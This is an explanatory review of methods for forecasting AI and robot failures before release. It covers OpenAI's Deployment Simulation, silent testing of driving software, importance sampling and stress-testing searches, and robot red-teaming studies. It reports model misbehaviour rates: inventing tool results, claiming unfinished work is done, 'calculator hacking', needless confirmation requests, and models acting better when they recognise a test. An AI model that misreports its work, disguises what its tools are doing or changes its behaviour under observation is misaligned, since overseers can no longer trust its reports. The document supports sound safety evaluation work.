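OpenAI's Deployment Simulation starts from records of how people used an earlier model, so nobody has to invent the queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps.

1. Take a random sample of past conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
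2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Settle on a list of behaviours and a way of grading each one, then count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. With a language model as the grader, they tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or claiming to have finished a task when it was incomplete. They settled their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

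Replaying real conversations has an advantage over conventional tests because models seldom recognise the replays as tests, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 99% of conventional tests.

The team compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual method, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the types of disallowed content that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective analyses.

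OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between predicted and real rates, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only the old rates would also score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the paper's method, Deployment Simulation, and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue unchanged.

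The individual forecasts differ much more. These are five of the 20, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
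| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 behaviours, Deployment Simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 and further off for nine. The team scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts, so common behaviours with large errors affected the total score most. The gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled the loss on invented facts, and calculator hacking was the next largest loss.

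In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it were running a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that their automated search would have caught it before that release. Two releases later, however, the real rate was 21 times the forecast, and the old rate would have been a much better guess.

Deployment Simulation's predictions were more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know before a release which rates will change that much, but they could reasonably treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate and be more sceptical of small ones.

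### Unrealistic tools and changed inputs

The new model may behave differently in the replay because the replay is unrealistic, or because people send it different messages after release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let R be a behaviour's real rate, A its rate in that replay, and B its rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations. B is the forecast, and its error is

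B/R = (A/R) × (B/A).

The ratio A/R measures the effect of an unrealistic environment, because A and R use the same model and conversations. B/A measures the effect of changed inputs. The two effects can offset each other, for example if the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it.

Most of the largest errors arose because the replay environment did not match the real one. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the real product's software, and has since fixed it. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

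OpenAI addresses this by having another language model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A language-model judge compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

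The small effect of changed inputs is encouraging, but it was measured across successive versions of one product with largely the same kinds of users. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the effect would stay small after a sudden change in what a model can do. They suggest using the most recent conversations, because rates often varied more from week to week within a release than they changed between releases.

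OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this would still miss failures that no past conversation could trigger.

### How far public data can replace private records

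Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's conversations. The team repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to see whether outsiders could do something similar. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

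That is a good average for data two to three years old, but errors differed greatly between behaviours. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or does longer tasks, including calculator hacking and misreporting finished work. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contained at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Few of these conversations would give a model much opportunity to misreport a long task.

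Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either, and the graders use that reasoning to judge some behaviours. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error on the misalignment behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Finding conversations that resemble current use therefore looks more important for an outside auditor than seeing the model's reasoning.

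### When there is no past use to replay

Extrapolation and replay both assume that future inputs resemble past ones, but even a small change in inputs can make forecasts of rare failures wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. In their password task, fitting the line only to the mildest attempts to extract the password roughly doubled the typical error, on a log scale, in forecasting the effect of the other attempts.

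Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a query could shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tested the right topics might therefore still get a poor forecast if the test queries were worded differently from those in real use.

A robot starting a new kind of work has no past inputs, and another robot's records are hard to replay. Conversations are easier to replay because everything up to the user's last message is fixed text, and the new model adds one reply that a grader can judge immediately. A robot's camera images, however, depend on the movements it has just made. If the new policy moves the arm left where the old one moved it right, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the new policy would see. Testers then need a simulator, such as a video world model, for everything that follows.

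Measuring an elicitation probability is also harder for a car. A tester can send a language model the same prompt 10,000 times, but a car will never meet the same cyclist in the same position twice. Testers could instead use a continuous measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between the car and the cyclist, and extend a line through the closest calls to forecast crashes. This would use data from trials without crashes, but the forecast would still be too low if the trials lacked a rare kind of hazard.

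### Limited trials

A small, supervised trial can supply some of the missing records. Waymo (2020) describes entering new places in stages. People first drive the cars, then the software drives with a trained operator ready to take over, and the company removes the operator only after a separate review. When the operator takes over to prevent a crash, no one sees what the software would have done next.

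*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) fills this gap by simulating the seconds after each takeover. The simulated car touched nothing in more than 99.9% of cases. There were 47 contacts, including minor ones, over 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles in 2019 and 2020. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 in simulation.

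The count therefore relies heavily on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a simulation has the car slow as the software intended but replays the other driver's recorded movements, that driver hits the car, although a real driver would probably have slowed too. Waymo handles such cases with models of human braking and swerving. For these results, the models gave one fixed reaction to each situation. Real reaction times vary, so a slower or faster reaction might have changed some outcomes.

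The driverless miles test the forecast only weakly. At the overall rate of about one contact per 130,000 miles, Waymo could expect half a contact in 65,000 miles, and it had one collision. That result is consistent with the forecast, but also with a much higher or lower rate. Waymo's full trial is large enough to reveal common problems, but it covers only about a forty-fifth of the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

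### Data from a related setting

Waymo also runs new software against recordings of earlier drives, which is the closest driving equivalent of Deployment Simulation. This is quick and cheap, and can use recordings from other places. The WildChat results suggest it is likely to work when the new job is similar to the old one. Conversations that were years out of date still gave useful forecasts for ordinary chat, but did badly where the model had a different kind of job.

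By the same reasoning, records from one warehouse might be a good guide to another where robots do the same work, but they would be a much weaker guide to a home, where a robot would meet pets, stairs and children. But the comparison with chat is only an analogy.

### Running silently beside a human driver

A company can also collect records in the new setting by running the software in shadow mode, or silent testing, where it receives live sensor data and computes what it would do but doesn't control the steering or brakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, recommends shadow mode for most safety-critical network deployments, after simulator tests and before a small live trial.

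This is a good way to find out how often each condition occurs in the new setting. Engineers can also look at each moment when the software and the driver disagreed.

In *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Wang (2021) has the software drive a virtual car in parallel with a real one driven by a human. The sensors are on the real car, so they don't show what the virtual car would see once the two separate. If the virtual car brakes harder than the real one by just one metre per second squared, it will be eight metres behind after four seconds. Wang therefore recalculates the positions of nearby objects from the virtual car's point of view. Each virtual car also has a limited lifetime, and new ones start at regular intervals.

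Moving the objects does not change how other drivers behave, because they are reacting to the real car. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) calls this the open loop problem. Its solution is to use the recorded scene as the starting point for a simulation in which the surrounding traffic responds to the silent software. Such a simulation again relies on the assumptions about human reactions that affected Waymo's count.

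Published tests show that silent running can reveal dangerous situations. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) demonstrated this in two simulated cases and one real one, using a danger index to select moments to examine. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) included field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road. The team ran several virtual cars with different starting states to explore more situations than the real car encountered. They found previously unknown unsafe scenarios, especially ones in which the software was prone to detect objects that weren't there.

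In the terms of ISO 21448, this moves scenarios out of Area 3, the unknown hazardous ones. To use silent running to forecast how often the software will fail, a company also needs to state the expected failure rate, hand over control and compare the forecast with the actual rate, as OpenAI did with its chat models. The rate measured during silent running could well be too low. For example, a careful driver slows down before a crossing, so the software never has to deal with a pedestrian at the higher speed it might have chosen.

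Silent running is harder to arrange for robots. If a person packs trays by hand, the images show human hands instead of the gripper the policy was trained with. The images match better when a person operates the robot by remote control. Engineers could then have noticed that the policy for the robot arm in the first section proposed grasps a few centimetres away from the operator's, but only if someone had tried it at a table of a different height.

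## Searching simulations for rare failures

A simulator can put a machine through situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test in the real world. But random simulation is slow when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Testers would need an average of about 2,800 random runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. Search methods find failures sooner by choosing which situations to simulate.

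*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. Finding any failure can be too easy to be informative. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause an unavoidable collision.

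Testers also can't infer much about the failure rate in use from the share of search runs that end in failure, because the search oversamples conditions where failure is likely. To estimate the rate from a search, they have to correct for that oversampling.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction. Let P(z) be the probability of situation z in normal use, and f(z) the chance that the machine fails in it. The failure rate is the same kind of weighted sum as before:

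μ = Σ P(z) × f(z).

Suppose the testers choose situations with different probabilities, Q(z). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z) leaves the total unchanged:

μ = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × f(z).

μ is the average of [P(z)/Q(z)] × f(z) when the situations come from Q. After N runs, the testers can therefore estimate μ by adding up the weights P(z)/Q(z) of the runs that failed and dividing by N.

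For example, the driving model that fails at half of stopped school buses (0.1% of cases) and at one in 10,000 other cases has a true failure rate of 0.06%. If testers include a stopped school bus in half of 1,000 simulated runs, each bus run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other run has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. About 250 bus runs fail, which adds 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.05% to the estimate. The other runs add 0.01% on average.

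The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate over many repeated tests, but only if Q gives some probability to every situation in which the machine can fail. If the testers simulated only school buses, the estimate would settle at 0.05%, a sixth too low, and further runs would make them more confident in it without correcting the error.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in nearly every individual test. In the 1,000-run example, there is a 95% chance that the model never fails away from the buses, which makes the estimate about 0.05%. In most of the remaining tests, a single failure elsewhere, with its weight of 2, raises the estimate to about 0.25%, four times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that the weights can grow large enough to make the estimate collapse.

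One safeguard against very large weights is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the normal mix. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues show in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) that if this share is 1 − α, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If a tenth of the runs come from the normal mix, the largest possible weight is 10. They also derive an upper bound on the failure rate that works with weighted failures, because the usual formulas for counting failures do not.

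On a simulated cruise control, this bound approached the true failure rate much faster than a bound from random runs. The advantage almost disappeared on a simulated drone, where the region the method marked as dangerous left out some failures. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random runs and a true rate of about 1.37%.

The number of runs that importance sampling saves depends largely on the failures outside the targeted region. In the school bus example, random testing needs about three times as many runs as importance sampling to reach the same precision. If the model never failed outside that region, random testing would need more than 600 times as many.

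Testers can also use the same simulations to forecast performance in a new setting. On the school run, where stopped buses make up 5% of cases, each simulation with a stopped bus has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the same 250 failures give an estimated failure rate of about 2.5%. The testers need no new simulations, but they must know the new mix of situations and assume that the model fails as often in each kind of situation as it did before.

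Testers have used importance sampling on commercial products. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied it to Comma AI's OpenPilot. They describe their work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss and Kochenderfer (2023) combined importance sampling with a statistical model that predicts where failures occur. They reported that their method was supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification process for the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

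### Learning where to look

Testers seldom know in advance where the failures are, so the cross-entropy method learns Q from failures as it finds them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that almost always answer school mathematics problems correctly. Engineers use "five nines" to mean 99.999% reliability.

They wrote nine problem templates with blanks for names and numbers, each of which could produce about 100,000 questions. Each model answered a question several times, and its most common answer counted. The method then worked as follows:

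1. Make every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of questions, run the model and keep the questions it gets wrong.
3. For each value of each blank, calculate its share of the wrong answers. Weight each question by P/Q, so that the current bias in the sampling does not distort the shares.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
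6. Mix in some of the original uniform sampling, then estimate the error rate by importance sampling.

On one template, 82% of the errors of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came from questions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. If 2/7 were one of ten equally likely fractions, step 4 would raise its probability from 10% to about 17% in the first round and to about 57% after ten rounds.

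The other two models had similar weaknesses. A single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors on one template and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on another. Qwen's template gave a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, and most of the errors came when the number of cups was one. The model then tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the question did not call for. In one example it answered 360 when the correct answer was 690.

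Taking the most common of several answers makes systematic errors stand out, because it removes many of the mistakes that vary between attempts. For Qwen on one template, the cross-entropy method needed 3.7 times fewer runs than uniform sampling when the model answered each question four times, and 16.4 times fewer when it answered 16 times.

The largest saving, 156-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 answers, was an outlier. Among the 17 combinations of model and template with the most answers per question and the least uniform sampling mixed in, the median saving was about 4.6-fold and the next largest was 17-fold. On another template, where Gemini's errors were spread more evenly, the method saved nothing. This fits the school bus arithmetic, in which a minority of scattered failures removes most of the potential saving.

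The savings may also be somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and reported the most efficient ones whose confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They could check this because they had stored 16 to 40 answers to each question and could draw from them a billion times. Someone testing a new model would not know the true rate, so they could not choose the batch size this way.

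Even so, the method can distinguish models that would score about the same on an ordinary test. On one template, the estimated error rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. All three were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen was wrong 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. These rates apply when every version of the question is equally likely. Qwen's errors would be far more common in a cookery app whose recipes mostly used one cup of water.

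The study's precise estimates were mostly for error rates of about 0.1% to 0.01%, or three to four nines of reliability, despite its title. If a batch contains no errors, this version of the method leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. When a model made no errors on a template, the researchers could give only an upper limit on its error rate, of about one in 190,000. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method gains little when errors are diffuse, and that they tested only fairly small models.

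### Approaching failure in stages

Subset simulation can start without any failures, provided that testers can measure how close each run came to one. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the idea as splitting an extreme probability into a product of moderate ones. Suppose a collision occurs in one of every 10,000 simulated crossings. The testers run 1,000 random crossings and find the gap between car and pedestrian that only the closest tenth fell below. They make small random changes to those 100 crossings to produce 1,000 that all have gaps at least that small, find the closest tenth again, and so on. After four stages, they have

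0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

This takes about 4,000 runs. If all the runs were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 19%. Random testing would need about 280,000 runs to match that. The real error is larger because the crossings in each stage are variations on a few crossings from the stage before.

The method works well when serious failures develop from near misses. It would work poorly for a car that brakes normally for almost everyone but cannot detect a pedestrian in a certain coat. The closest calls among the first 1,000 simulated crossings would probably involve late braking, so the search would move toward similar cases and away from pedestrians in that coat.

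For some failures, there is no obvious way to measure how close a system came to failing. For example, when a user tries to talk a language model into breaking its rules, a refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying. *SCARCE* replaces the hand-made measure with one learned from the internal activity of a second model that judges safety.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail. A separate program controls disturbances in the simulation, such as wind, other drivers' movements or sensor errors, and learns by trial and error. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty if the simulation ends without one. The penalty is larger the further the system was from failing. At every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance is also added to the program's reward. Adding logarithms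 is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program scores best when it causes a failure through a likely sequence of events.

Lee and colleagues used this method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, and the pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft.

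The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a near mid-air collision. In nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X allowed one about 1.7 times in 10,000, roughly a thousandth as often. For the 82 encounters where the search found none, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

They also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the program for making the new one fail while the old one stayed safe. Developers of general-purpose models could use this method to find what an update has made worse.

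### Searching for many kinds of failure

A program that gets its best score from the most likely failure isn't rewarded for finding a different one. The cross-entropy method can have a similar weakness when it models the dangerous region with simple bell curves. In a driving simulation in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the method produced too few failures in two areas where they were common and too many in an area where they were rare.

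*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bell curves with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. The method first simulates random disturbances and records how close each one brings the system to failure. From these records, the diffusion model learns to produce disturbances that bring the system as close to failure as requested. The method then requests more dangerous disturbances, simulates them, retrains the model on the most dangerous results and repeats these steps until enough of the disturbances cause failures.

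The team compared the methods on five simulated problems. In one, a spacecraft had to land on a pad despite sensor errors. It missed about once in 1.8 million random runs, so collecting roughly 1,000 failures for comparison took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core. The diffusion method was limited to 100,000 simulations.

After training, 67% of its landings missed the pad, and those misses resembled 88% of the genuine failures. Adaptive stress testing missed the pad in 91% of landings, but those failures resembled only 3% of the genuine ones. The cross-entropy method found none. A test that causes more failures can therefore reveal much less about how a system fails.

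### A trial on a commercial truck planner

Researchers had tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling mainly on simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on driving software from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Most of the team were at Stanford University, and the rest worked for Torc.

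In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of a truck on a highway. At each moment, the researchers added an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors followed a bell curve that widened with distance, and their standard deviation along the road was two metres when the vehicle was 50 metres ahead. A simple driving program crashed in 40.1% of runs with random errors.

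| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | none | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Both searches therefore found collisions that random testing had missed, using fewer runs in total, even counting those used for training. The diffusion results include nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

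The searches chose sensor errors to cause collisions, and the researchers did not reweight the results to correct for this, so neither percentage is a failure rate for trucks on a road. The random runs come closest to measuring a rate. They produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, so by the rule of three the rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but only for this manoeuvre, simulator and pattern of errors. A rate per mile would also depend on how often vehicles cut in.

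Warner and colleagues assumed the error pattern rather than measuring it on Torc's sensors. They treated the bell curve as the worst performance that a safety requirement would allow, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. However, their model treats the error at each moment as independent of the one before. A misaligned camera could produce a small error in the same direction every time, which this model would count as extremely unlikely. This assumed worst case may therefore cover the size of errors but not how long they last.

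Adaptive stress testing kept finding the same pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. Once the program had learned a sequence of errors that reliably caused a collision, repeating it was the surest way to earn a high score. The sequence still caused collisions in all 100 runs when the researchers moved the cut-in point five metres closer, and in all 100 when they moved it five metres further away. The diffusion method caused far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and required errors that were much more likely to occur.

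The researchers then used principal component analysis to look for patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. Each collision had a long list of position errors, one for every moment. The analysis finds the combinations of errors that vary most between collisions, so that a few scores can summarise each list. The researchers used a clustering program to sort the scores into three groups, then reversed the analysis to turn each group back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure".

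Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario the team tried. The largest values also tended to fall just before impact, which shows engineers when the truck is most sensitive to a wrong position. But the first three components explained only 40% of the variation. All 300 collisions also came from the search that had settled on one pattern, so the three groups may be variations of that pattern. The team did not apply the analysis to the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, which would have been too few to group reliably.

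Torc's planner, which is not a general-purpose model, generates possible paths, picks one using a hierarchy of rules, and then adjusts it mathematically for safety and comfort. Both search methods treat the software as a black box, so testers could also apply them to a learned driving model. The search might be harder, though, because many things besides a wrong position can cause a model that works directly from camera images to fail.

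### Test scenes for general-purpose robot models

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in four vision-language-action models. In their simulation, a robot arm must pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge. The search begins with scenes that differ as much as possible from those already tried. After at least one success and one failure, it trains a small program to predict failure from the object, its position and orientation. It then favours scenes that are unlike earlier ones and where the model is likely to fail. Each search ran 200 scenes, and the team repeated it ten times.

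| Model | Failures in random scenes | Failures in varied scenes, without prediction | Failures with the best predictive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

The prediction program produced nearly all the improvement, and choosing varied scenes made almost no difference by itself. For three of the models, the failures must therefore cluster around certain objects and positions. OpenVLA failed so often that a search could add little.

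Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", but they tested the same model both times and changed only the choice of scenes. The 35.6% failure rate implied by the first figure is still the better estimate of how often the arm fails in scenes picked at random. The failures were also common. A policy that failed once in 10,000 scenes would probably not fail at all in 200 tries, leaving the prediction program no failures to learn from.

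In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for robot failures that could cause damage or injury. They added one hazard, such as a knife or a fragile object, to simulated household scenes in which the robot could still do its task safely. An automated search then adjusted each scene until the robot did something unsafe. Across six models, 64.9% to 95.5% of trials in the resulting scenes ended in unsafe behaviour.

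More capable models behaved unsafely more often. The older OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the original tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the trials with a hazard, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. A likely reason is that a robot has to be fairly competent to reach the hazard and pick it up. Developers therefore can't assume that a higher task score means a lower risk of injury.

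Scenes that the search had adjusted for one model also caused unsafe behaviour in the others, in 38% to 69% of single trials. This suggests that a second model would be a weak safeguard against the first one's mistakes. Part of the overlap comes from the scenes themselves, because they caused unsafe behaviour in 39% to 57% of trials even before the search adjusted them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the models on physical robot arms. On three tasks that the arms normally completed more than 90% of the time, adding hazards led to unsafe behaviour in over 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. This supports the finding from simulation that such failures are possible. How often they would occur in a kitchen depends on how often someone leaves a knife in the robot's way, which the study did not try to measure.

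### What limits these methods in practice

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a car company what they thought of this kind of research. The practitioners were most concerned about end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. Their top questions were how to test such a system and how to argue that the testing was complete. The researchers found 17 relevant papers, 16 on generating dangerous scenarios and only one on completeness.

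The company already used methods such as subset simulation. Its practitioners said the main difficulty was the number of dimensions, the separate quantities that a search can vary. Even simple scenarios have many. In one of Delecki and colleagues' problems, a car crosses a junction while errors affect four measurements of another vehicle at each of 24 moments, which makes 96 dimensions. Trying every combination of just two values for each dimension would take 2⁹⁶ runs, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

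Importance sampling also becomes unstable in many dimensions, because a run's weight is the product of its weights at every step. If a search makes an error twice as likely as normal at each of 24 steps, a run with all 24 errors has a weight of about one in 17 million. A run with fewer errors can have a weight many thousands of times larger, so a few runs may determine the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) presents a method that has less to learn because it chooses each disturbance according to the current state. For example, it learns to topple a balancing pole by pushing it the way it is already leaning.

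Practitioners also doubted whether some scenarios were realistic, such as those from searches that only try to make a car break a rule, or from attacks that alter individual pixels in ways a real camera might never record. The methods were also hard to apply in practice, because many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its engineers cannot freely change, and several methods need a long chain of tools. The practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, since each paper tends to use its own scenarios.

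Failures that the simulator cannot represent are a more basic problem. The practitioners had seen real perception systems partly or completely miss pedestrians because of the colour of their clothes. The truck simulation could not have revealed anything similar, because it only shifted the position of a vehicle that the truck had already detected. The estimated failure rate leaves out any situation that the simulator cannot produce, whatever Q the testers choose and however many runs they add.

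The practitioners rated 12 open questions, and the credibility of simulators scored 4.2 out of 5, just behind the top two at 4.4. Warner and colleagues also left the gap between simulation and reality unexplored. Engineers searching for the robot arm's weakness would have needed a simulator that could change the height of the table and reproduce the arm's response to within a few centimetres.

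## Predicting robot failures with edited images and generated video

A conventional simulator would need accurate digital copies of the table, the arm, the cameras and every object to reveal the robot arm's trouble with table height. Engineers build these by hand, then adjust the picture until it resembles what the robot's cameras record. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports that this adjustment can take experts months. Engineers must repeat much of this work for a new room with new objects. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that physics engines also simplify the laws of motion to save computing time, and that they simulate cloth and other soft objects poorly. Trials on real robots are slow too. *GigaWorld-1* cites tests of the OpenVLA policy in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work.

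Generative models let engineers skip most of the work of building test scenes. An image editor can add a person beside a table from a one-sentence instruction, and a video model has already learned from its training footage roughly how towels fold and liquids pour. But nobody wrote the rules these models follow, so engineers can't check them one at a time. Mei and colleagues report that video models sometimes make objects appear, vanish or change shape in physically impossible ways.

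### Forecasts from edited photographs

In February 2025, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented RoboART, which predicts failures without simulating any movement. It edits photographs from the robot's cameras and measures how unfamiliar the results are to the policy:

1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary attempts.
2. Have an image editor change one factor, such as the colour of the light. The editor makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model keeps the best one or rejects them all.
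3. Show each edited photograph to the policy and record its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the scene inside the policy.
4. Measure how far this embedding is from the most similar embeddings of ordinary photographs.
5. Flag the photograph if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of photographs flagged.

The threshold depends on the policy's success rate under ordinary conditions. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the distance that 35% of ordinary photographs exceed, so the forecast for ordinary conditions is correct by construction. If 80% of photographs exceed the threshold after a change of lighting, the predicted success rate under that lighting is 20%.

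The team tested RoboART on two policies for the same arm, each of which normally succeeded about 65% of the time. They made 100 edited photographs for each of twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. Then they made the same changes in the laboratory and ran each policy at least 20 times per change, for more than 500 real trials.

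RoboART correctly predicted the result described in the first section, that the new table height would hurt the policy's performance far more than the person's presence would. The method measures changes in the policy's embedding, which can be sensitive to where objects appear in the overhead camera's view and still ignore a bystander, even though a person changes much more of the picture than a few centimetres of table height do.

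Across the twelve changes, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7. Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within the noise of 20 trials per change. That seems right only for the first policy, because chance variation in 20 trials produces an average error of at most about 9 points.

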